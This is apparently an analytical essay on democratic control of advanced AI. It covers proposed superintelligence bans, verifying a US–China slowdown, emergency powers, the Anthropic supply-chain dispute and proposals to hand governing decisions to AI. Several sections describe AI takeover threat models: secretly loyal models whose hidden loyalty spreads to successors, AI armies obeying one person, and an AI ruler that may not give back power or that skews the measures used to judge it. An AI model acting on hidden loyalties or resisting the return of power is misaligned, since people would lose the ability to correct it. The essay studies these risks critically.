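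Some members of Congress want to stop superintelligence. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban it and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause and a ban on the first day of the new Congress. Sanders told the Senate in December that AI was a national emergency, and he plans to revive the bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

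*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, includes systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so the bill could ban AGI as well as superintelligence. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It would also last until officials had staffed the new department, so a dispute over hiring or funding could prolong it even if the safety rules were ready.

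| Step in 2026 | Who decided | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Employees of AI companies | A request for ways to slow down |
| "We Must Pace the Frontier" | Amodei | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators |
| OpenAI's pauses | OpenAI | OpenAI sets the conditions for resuming |
| White House Accord | Trump and six companies | Voluntary, with deadlines from 31 December |
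| US–China dialogue | Trump and Xi | Talks and an incident channel, with no limit on development |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Members of Congress proposed it | In committee |

An elected president approved two of these steps, but no elected legislature has decided any of them. Companies made the only actual pauses in the table. Supporters of a pause see it as a way to give elected bodies time. Phil Aroneanu, whose group Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign in December for a halt to all frontier development, told the Associated Press that a pause would let Congress write better laws. Congress would first have to enact the pause, which requires the same votes and presidential signature as any other law, though a simple pause might be quicker to write than a full set of rules.

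Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system for slowing development could let a government hold back every company except one it favoured. A legislature could reduce this danger by setting one standard for all companies and letting them challenge a pause in court.

### Whether one democracy can slow down alone

The usual objection to a slowdown is that if the United States slowed down, China would not. A one-sided pause might achieve little, for the reasons discussed earlier, but the objection doesn't rule out a slowdown by both. For that, each government needs to know whether the other is cheating and have a reason not to cheat.

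Let *S* be the value to one country of a slowdown that both respect, *W* the value of cheating successfully, and *R* the value of returning to a race after getting caught. If the other country catches cheating in time with probability *d*, cheating doesn't pay as long as

*d* > (*W* − *S*) / (*W* − *R*).

If *S* is 10 and *R* is 4, inspectors have to catch cheating at least 45% of the time when *W* is 15, and at least 83% of the time when *W* is 40. But if a government believes that whoever builds superintelligence first would probably lose control of it, *W* may be less than *S*, in which case the government has no reason to cheat even without inspectors. Shared research on the danger could therefore make an agreement easier to keep, if both sides believe it.

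Hardware would be easier to verify than software. Large data centres are hard to hide, and inspectors could count their chips or check how companies use them. Lau and colleagues report that after a scandal over chip sales to China, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to verify where its chips are. Davidson points out that better algorithms need no new buildings, so a company could improve its systems very quickly without outsiders noticing. Inspectors might need access to the research itself, which companies and armies would be reluctant to allow.

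Past arms control agreements show the risks of limiting only what is easy to count and of leaving out inspections. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads. Both countries then put more warheads on each missile. An agreement that limited computing power but not algorithms could fail in the same way. The Biological Weapons Convention, also signed in 1972, banned biological weapons but did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built a very large biological weapons programme.

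Congress could pass a pause that would begin only when China adopted the same limits and end if inspectors could no longer confirm that China was observing them. This would answer the main objection to slowing down, though it would let China prevent the pause by refusing to adopt the limits. The summary of the Sanders and Casar bill says the United States would pursue international agreements against superintelligence, but doesn't say the American pause would depend on them.

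China might have reasons to agree. Davidson thinks that because China isn't in the strongest position, it could benefit from a deal that gave it a greater role in governing powerful AI. The Decoder criticised Amodei's June essay for treating cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that uses supply chains and export controls against autocracies. Export controls may preserve an American lead, which would make a short pause safer. But China is unlikely to accept a slowdown it sees as a way to keep it behind.

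Davidson doesn't think the time for a pause has come, but he wants an agreement ready before a crisis because negotiations are slow. The history of the nuclear test ban supports his view. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks in 1958 and failed for years to agree on inspections. In July 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, they finished a treaty in under two weeks by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. The US Senate debated the treaty and approved it by 80 votes to 19 that September.

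## Emergency powers, concentrated power and handing decisions to AI

A president with emergency powers, the head of an AI company or an AI system could decide faster than a legislature, but speed doesn't help any of them predict where AI will lead. Some people want one of them to decide because they expect no second chance with superintelligence, unlike after the Cuban missile crisis, which ended without a war and left governments able to negotiate a test ban. If these alternatives are to replace democratic control, they should pass the same four tests, or their supporters should explain why people ought to accept them anyway.

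### The vulnerable world argument

Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for much stronger government powers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (useful) or grey (a mixture of good and bad). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Physicists didn't know in advance that nuclear weapons would need rare materials and large factories. If anyone could have made one at home, a single angry person could have destroyed a city.

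The argument has four steps:

1. If people keep inventing things, they will at some point draw a black ball. Bostrom doesn't claim to know this, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.
2. Under present conditions, somebody would use it. Police can't reliably stop individuals or small groups, countries can't reliably stop one another, and among billions of people a few want to cause mass destruction.
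3. People can't avoid the problem by giving up invention altogether, or by changing everyone's motives.
4. So the world would need extremely effective policing to stop individuals before they act, and global governance strong enough to stop states.

To illustrate how much policing some black balls might require, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones. AI would screen the recordings and alert officers to anything suspicious. He accepts that such a system could also help a tyrant.

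A milder system might not be enough. Suppose a million people could make a devastating weapon, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any year. The chance that at least one tries is about 63% a year. If the police stop 99% of attempts, the chance of a disaster falls to about 1% a year, which is still 63% over a century. To reduce the risk to 1% over a century, the police would have to stop 99.99% of attempts.

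The argument is strongest for AI that anyone can run on an ordinary computer. As long as the most dangerous models need large data centres, a government can inspect those buildings and leave everyone else alone. The first step is also less informative than it looks, because nobody knows what share of the balls is black. It is a reason to buy some insurance, but a worldwide surveillance system, unlike ordinary insurance, adds a danger of its own, since whoever controlled it could find and arrest their opponents before they organised.

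### Emergencies that don't end

In a crisis, the Roman Republic appointed a dictator with full authority for at most six months, whose job was to preserve the constitution, not change it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, gives the example of Cincinnatus, who took the office in 458 BC, dealt with the military threat and resigned after sixteen days. But in 82 BC Sulla became dictator with no time limit, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. Rost cites an analysis by John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, who found that modern emergency provisions have the same weakness, in that they provide better ways to grant power than to get it back.

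Germany's government suspended civil liberties by decree the day after the Reichstag fire of February 1933, and the decree stayed in force until 1945. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and US presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades. Britain handled emergency powers better in the Second World War. Parliament postponed the general election, but voters removed Winston Churchill's government in July 1945, before the war with Japan had ended. Even so, the government kept wartime identity cards until 1952.

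Voters can usually tell when a war is over, but the threat from dangerous technologies has no clear end. Someone could invent another one capable of devastating civilisation next year, and a government that found no threat could claim its surveillance had prevented one. New Humanist, a British magazine, warns that fear of superintelligence could lead democracies to suspend freedoms. It says new AI laws should be open to challenge, limited in scope and reversible, and criticises the EU's AI Act for having no firm expiry dates.

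An emergency ruler can pass the test of authorisation if a legislature grants the powers by statute. The other tests are more difficult to pass. Secrecy makes the ruler's decisions hard to challenge, and surveillance makes opposition risky. Voters can remove an elected president only if the president holds the next election and it is fair.

### The Department of War and Anthropic

A 2026 dispute shows how the same power can be used both to protect and to coerce. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and was the first leading AI company to put models on the government's classified networks. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the company would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

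Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates from the court's opinion. On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" within three days. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude was a supply chain risk, and on 6 March his department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

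The government also went well beyond military systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Trump and Hegseth told all federal agencies to permanently stop using Anthropic's products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The court called the government's evidence "slim".

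The government had relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

| | California, 27 August | Washington, D.C., 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | The risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | Against the government | For the government, by two votes to one |
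| Main reason | A supplier that openly enforces its contract is not an adversary | Training Claude to refuse some tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive |

According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Washington judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that only its actions mattered. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

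The government has a reasonable case that it was protecting the country. An army can't plan an operation around a system that may refuse an order halfway through. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the California court gave too little weight to this uncertainty. An elected government also has a better claim than a company to decide how the military fights.

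But the department could have met this need by ending the contract. The announcement also came four days before the formal finding, which suggests punishment. Seventeen former national security officials called this sequence "the hallmark of pretext" in a brief quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They warned that the ruling lets any administration punish a company that falls out of favour, and discourages developers from building safeguards that the department might dislike. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it.

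Both motives may have been present, although Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the Washington court rejected Anthropic's claim that the department had retaliated against it for its views on AI safety. Judges are often reluctant to overrule the military in wartime. The same court gave weight to "an active military conflict" when it refused in April to suspend the label, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

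On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). On 18 November the government asked the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018. As of early December, there was no sign of a decision.

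Anthropic was able to challenge the government in public and won one of the two cases. But it had to wait almost seven months for the Washington ruling while the department removed its products, and a small company might not have survived that long.

This case should worry supporters of strong AI safety laws, because a safety agency would also need the power to exclude a product quickly. Congress could make that power harder to abuse by requiring a written finding of a specific danger before any exclusion order, limiting the order to the systems at risk, and specifying that a safeguard the supplier has disclosed isn't in itself a danger. Congress could also have prevented much of the dispute between the cabinet secretary and the company by deciding for itself when the military may use AI in autonomous weapons.

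### Ruling without other people's help

A ruler who abuses emergency powers still needs people to carry out the orders. In March 1920, soldiers seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Civil servants refused to work for him, millions of workers went on strike, and he fled within days. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup sent troops to Moscow, but the troops didn't storm the parliament, and the coup collapsed.

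Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection. They describe three ways it could happen:

- A head of state or a company's chief executive replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey that one person.
- Somebody secretly trains a system to serve them while it appears to serve the public. Because AI systems help build their successors, the hidden loyalty could spread to later models.
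- A few people keep the most capable systems to themselves, and use them to plan, hack and develop weapons faster than anyone else can respond.

A plot that needs many people is hard to keep secret. Suppose a coup needs the help of 1,000 officers, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. If the plotters instead use 1,000 copies of one AI model, the copies will probably all make the same choice. If the model has a 1% chance of refusing, there is then about a 99% chance that no copy refuses.

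Companies pose this danger as well as governments. A chief executive who controlled a secretly loyal model could gain more power than any official, and would fail all four tests. Nationalising the companies doesn't necessarily solve this. Leicht's *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* warns that a hasty takeover on security grounds could entrench concentrated power, because the government would then hold both the army and the best AI.

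The argument depends on AI systems that can do nearly all the work of an army and a civil service, including physical work. Nobody has such systems yet, but governments will probably adopt them gradually, and each step will look like an ordinary saving. Limits should therefore be in place before AI replaces the last soldiers.

### Losing influence without a coup

Citizens could lose power even if nobody tried to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and markets serve people partly because they need people. A state that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has reasons to educate them and to listen when they strike. If AI does the work, those reasons weaken. Elections may continue, but the winners will depend more on the owners of AI systems than on voters.

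The effects could reinforce each other. Companies that use less human labour would grow faster and have more money to lobby against rules that protect human jobs. If they succeeded, people would lose more bargaining power. AI systems might also produce most of the news and entertainment, and so influence what voters ask for. All this could happen without malice, because a manager who refuses to replace workers may lose customers to a competitor who does replace them.

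Oil states offer some evidence of what can happen when a government needs less from its citizens. Many governments that earn most of their income from oil are autocratic, but researchers disagree about whether oil causes autocracy, and Norway remained a healthy democracy after it found oil. Norway already had strong institutions and a public that was used to controlling them, which suggests that a country should decide who will own and tax AI before its citizens lose their bargaining power. In the United States, individual income and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue, so a large fall in employment would quite quickly change what the government depends on.

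### AI that refuses, and control that several bodies share

If soldiers have protected democracies by refusing orders, developers could try to build AI that refuses too. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents, especially those working for governments, should refuse to break the law even when the person in charge tells them to. An AI police officer would refuse to arrest an opposition leader without legal grounds, as a conscientious human officer should.

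This would restore one important check, but the check depends on the law and on how the AI interprets it. A ruling party can change the law first. In 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without parliament, after the police had arrested many members who would have voted no. A system that followed each new statute literally might have obeyed everything that came afterwards. If developers tell the system to look beyond the statute and protect the constitution, it has to decide what the constitution means, perhaps within minutes and against the advice of the president's lawyers.

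The proposal also wouldn't have settled the dispute over Claude. Anthropic's limits went beyond what the law prohibits, so a model that refused only unlawful orders would have suited the Department of War better. But even that model might refuse an order the department considered lawful.

The other main safeguard is to divide control. For example, a military AI could require approval from several bodies before it used force inside the country. Suppose five bodies each have an independent 10% chance of approving an unlawful seizure of power and a 90% chance of approving a genuine defence.

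| Approvals needed | Chance of an unlawful seizure | Chance of approving a genuine defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | More than 99.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 59% |

A majority rule does well on both counts here. But if one party controls three of the five bodies, their decisions are no longer independent, and the chance of a seizure returns to about 10%. All five could also conspire and share the power. Independent auditors would still have to check that the AI obeys the approval rule and has no hidden loyalty. If they can't detect such loyalties reliably, the number of approvals required makes little difference.

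### The case for a handover

An AI that may refuse the president's order already holds some political power. Supporters of a handover want to go further and deliberately transfer governing decisions to AI systems. They think AI rule could be good for humans, which distinguishes them from people who would welcome humanity's replacement by AI. The blogger Scott Alexander defends several versions of a handover in an October 2026 essay, which Teslo (2026) criticises in *Handing over humanity*.

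The weakest version of handing decisions to AI keeps elected human leaders but makes AI soldiers loyal to democracy itself. Its purpose is to prevent AI-enabled coups. If a person or small group can command an army of machines, somebody will eventually be tempted to take over. Sharing control among several people doesn't remove this danger, because they could be tempted together, so the machines must be built to refuse orders to carry out a coup.

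In the next version, an AI runs for president. It is more honest and competent than the other candidates, has no interests of its own, and agrees more closely with a voter's opinions. People who believe the state exists to serve its citizens seem to have little reason to reject it for not being human. If voters amended the constitution and then elected it, it would be better authorised than many governments. But nobody can test in advance, with complete confidence, whether it would leave office after losing the next election.

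A stronger version gives every citizen a personal AI delegate, trained on that person's views. The delegates would study each bill and bargain with one another, and citizens could overrule their own delegate at any time. This would greatly reduce the problem of voters lacking time to follow AI policy. But most delegates would probably run on a few companies' models. If one company supplied 40% of them and its model switched 5% of those votes from yes to no, the margin would change by four percentage points, enough to decide a close vote. Citizens who relied on delegates for years might also lose the knowledge they needed to overrule them.

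In the strongest version of handing decisions to AI, people who were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned would ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit". That would offer the greatest possible benefit and the least protection against a mistake. Once people had authorised the decision, they could revise it only if the AI let them.

### Whether people may give up self-government

Teslo's main objection is that handing decisions to AI ends self-determination even if everything goes well. People would live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decided. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have consented. She describes a conversation with somebody building AI at a large company who expected such an outcome and saw no alternative. His expectation is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't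 make the outcome legitimate.

A defender could answer that people could consent to a handover by voting for it. John Stuart Mill considered a similar case in *On Liberty* (1859) and argued that a person's freedom doesn't include the freedom to sell himself into slavery, because the sale ends the freedom that justified it. The objection is even stronger for a country, because the voters would also bind children who had no say and who, unlike children born under a constitution, couldn't later amend the arrangement.

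How much weight to give self-government is still partly a value judgement. If human rule meant a high chance of nuclear war and AI rule meant safety, many people might give up their vote. Teslo's objection shows that they would lose something important, but not that the loss would always be too great.

On 25 November, Dario Amodei rejected the idea of handing control to AI, after Axios reported that some people at Anthropic favoured giving some decisions to superintelligent AI. Axios stood by its report. In his post, reproduced at length on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, Amodei points out that autocrats have claimed for thousands of years to govern better and faster than democracies. He argues that people should not trade legitimacy for efficiency even if the autocrats were right, and that the same argument applies to AI. Sam Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according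 to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

Amodei distinguishes governing people from automating tasks. He thinks it is often good for AI to drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. He makes exceptions, including one for AI research, where he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build its successors without meaningful human supervision. Asianet Newsable reports him as saying that no single authority should set all these limits. Society, governments, companies and individuals would each set some of them.

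Amodei's distinction is clear for a self-driving car but much less so inside a government. In the Netherlands, the tax authority used software to help choose which families to investigate for childcare benefit fraud. Officials wrongly accused thousands of parents and demanded large repayments, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Selecting files for inspection helped decide which citizens the state would treat as criminals, even though it looks like a task. Many such automated tasks could together amount to a handover that nobody voted on. A legislature could apply the distinction more usefully by asking whether a system's output changes somebody's rights or duties and, if so, requiring a named official to answer for it.

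Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei has consistently opposed AI rule, but argues that neither Anthropic nor its competitors have a workable way to prevent it. He thinks every alternative he has seen is either worse than handing control to AI or too unstable to last, so the only better course is not to build superintelligence. Boaz Barak proposes using AI monitoring to keep humans in control and trusted systems ahead of dangerous ones. Mowshowitz points out that this plan would need a limit on the rate of AI progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

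Competition is the main reason to expect such arrangements to break down. If one army has a person check every decision and its enemy doesn't, the enemy may act first. Competing banks face a less dramatic version of the same problem. Human control may still be possible, since countries have sometimes kept limits that put each of them at a disadvantage, and Mowshowitz presents his view as a judgement about the plans he knows. But a company building superintelligence should be able to describe how people would remain in charge of it. "Legitimate democratic processes" is a goal, but Amodei's post doesn't explain how voters could enforce a decision against a system far more capable than they are.

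### When people cannot understand their ruler

Rost asks whether even a carefully limited handover of authority to AI could work. He imagines a superintelligence with authority over one defined area, such as checking compliance with treaties. The AI tries to do its job, humans can override it, and its mandate expires unless they renew it. He tests this arrangement against six standards from political theory and AI safety, including legitimacy, accountability and whether people can correct the AI.

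Rost compares AI with several existing institutions, including central banks, that also know more than the legislators who supervise them. A central bank may explain itself badly, but a committee can question its governor, and politicians can appoint somebody else. These checks work separately, so one can fail while the others continue. He argues that a large enough gap in ability makes them fail together. If legislators can't judge the AI's performance, they also can't evaluate its explanations or know when to replace it.

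He distinguishes a system whose reasoning people can't see from one whose reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. Better research tools might solve the first problem. He thinks political theory has no answer yet to the second, because its ideas of public justification and control depend on rulers and citizens having roughly similar minds. He is less pessimistic about accountability, which he thinks technical progress could partly restore.

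People often trust decisions they can't follow. Patients trust surgeons, for example, because they can compare surgeons' results and other surgeons can spot bad work. A superintelligence would be harder to judge this way, since it might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it, and it might influence the measures people used to judge it. But some answers are much easier to check than to find. A proof can take years to discover and an afternoon to verify. People could therefore keep meaningful control where they can check the answer, though they have no similar way to check a claim that a tax reform will make society happier in thirty years.

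Limits on the AI's authority may also erode. In Rost's account, legislators hand over another area each time the AI does well, crises push it beyond its mandate, and some problems don't fit neatly within any boundary. Each extension could be legal. Requiring a separate vote and an expiry date for every new area would slow this down, but legislators who had come to depend on the AI would probably renew its authority anyway.

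Critics could say that Rost gets his result by definition, because he uses democratic standards to judge something he has defined as beyond human understanding. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same standards, and that failing them for a clear reason is informative. But his conclusion depends on the assumption that a superintelligence couldn't explain itself in terms people can follow. Nobody knows whether that is true, which is a good reason not to give such a system permanent power before finding out.

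### Permanent grants of power under uncertainty

A simple model shows how much reversibility matters. Suppose a good ruler, human or AI, would produce a result worth 100, a bad one would produce 0, and democratic control is worth *D*. The new ruler is good with probability *g*. If the ruler is bad, people manage to take the power back with probability *r* and return to democratic control. They should grant the power only if

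*g* > *D*(1 − *r*) / (100 − *rD*).

Let *D* be 60 if democratic control has enough time to work. A 50% chance that it is fatally slow reduces *D* to 30.

| Chance of taking the power back | Confidence needed if democracy has time | Confidence needed if democracy may be too slow |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 30% |
| 50% | 43% | 18% |
| 90% | 13% | 4% |

If one person is 20% confident in the new ruler and another is 50% confident, both would accept a grant of power that they had a 90% chance of being able to take back. Both would refuse a permanent grant if democracy has time to act, and they would disagree about it only if democracy may be too slow. So people can often agree on a reversible grant even when they disagree about how much to trust whoever receives it.

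In the model, a bad ruler is no worse than a catastrophe caused by slow democracy. If permanent tyranny is much worse, scoring −100, the confidence needed for a permanent grant of power in the slower case rises from 30% to 65%. The chance of taking power back also depends on who receives it. Giving a president power for six months can be fairly safe if soldiers and courts enforce the deadline. A grant of the same length to a superintelligence is safe only if the system gives the power back willingly or people can force it to, and forcing it may be impossible.

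Those who fear delay have a serious point. Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, unless development slows, according to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. If he is right, a legislature that spends two years on an ideal law may finish too late. But he proposes pausing progress in the most advanced AI until security and alignment catch up, not giving power to someone who can decide faster.

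His remedy suggests a distinction between the power to stop something and the power to run everything. A government could let an official halt a training run for 30 days, and require both a court and the legislature to approve any extension. If the official was wrong, the company would lose a month and perhaps some of its lead. If a government gives an official unlimited surveillance powers, or gives an AI command of the army, there may be nobody left who can correct a mistake. An emergency is a good argument for the power to halt training, but a much weaker one for unlimited surveillance or AI command of the army.

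### What each side has to assume

| Position | What its supporters must assume |
|---|---|
| Broad emergency powers | Weaker measures won't stop the danger, officials can recognise it in time, and they will later give the powers back |
| Control by companies | Their leaders will choose the public interest over profit and power, although voters can't remove them |
| A permanent handover to AI | People can verify that the AI is aligned, it will stay aligned as the world changes, and its benefits justify the loss of self-government |
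| Not building superintelligence | Every capable country and company will hold back, or the others can stop those that don't |
| Democratic control | Institutions have enough time or can gain it by slowing AI down, and people keep enough power to enforce their decisions |

Governments can test some of these assumptions before anyone has to rely on them. They can test whether auditors can find hidden loyalties. They can also practise removing an AI system from an office that depends on it, and measure how long the staff take to resume the work. A government should not expect to take power back from a system that commands an army if it can't manage without one that only sorts benefit claims.
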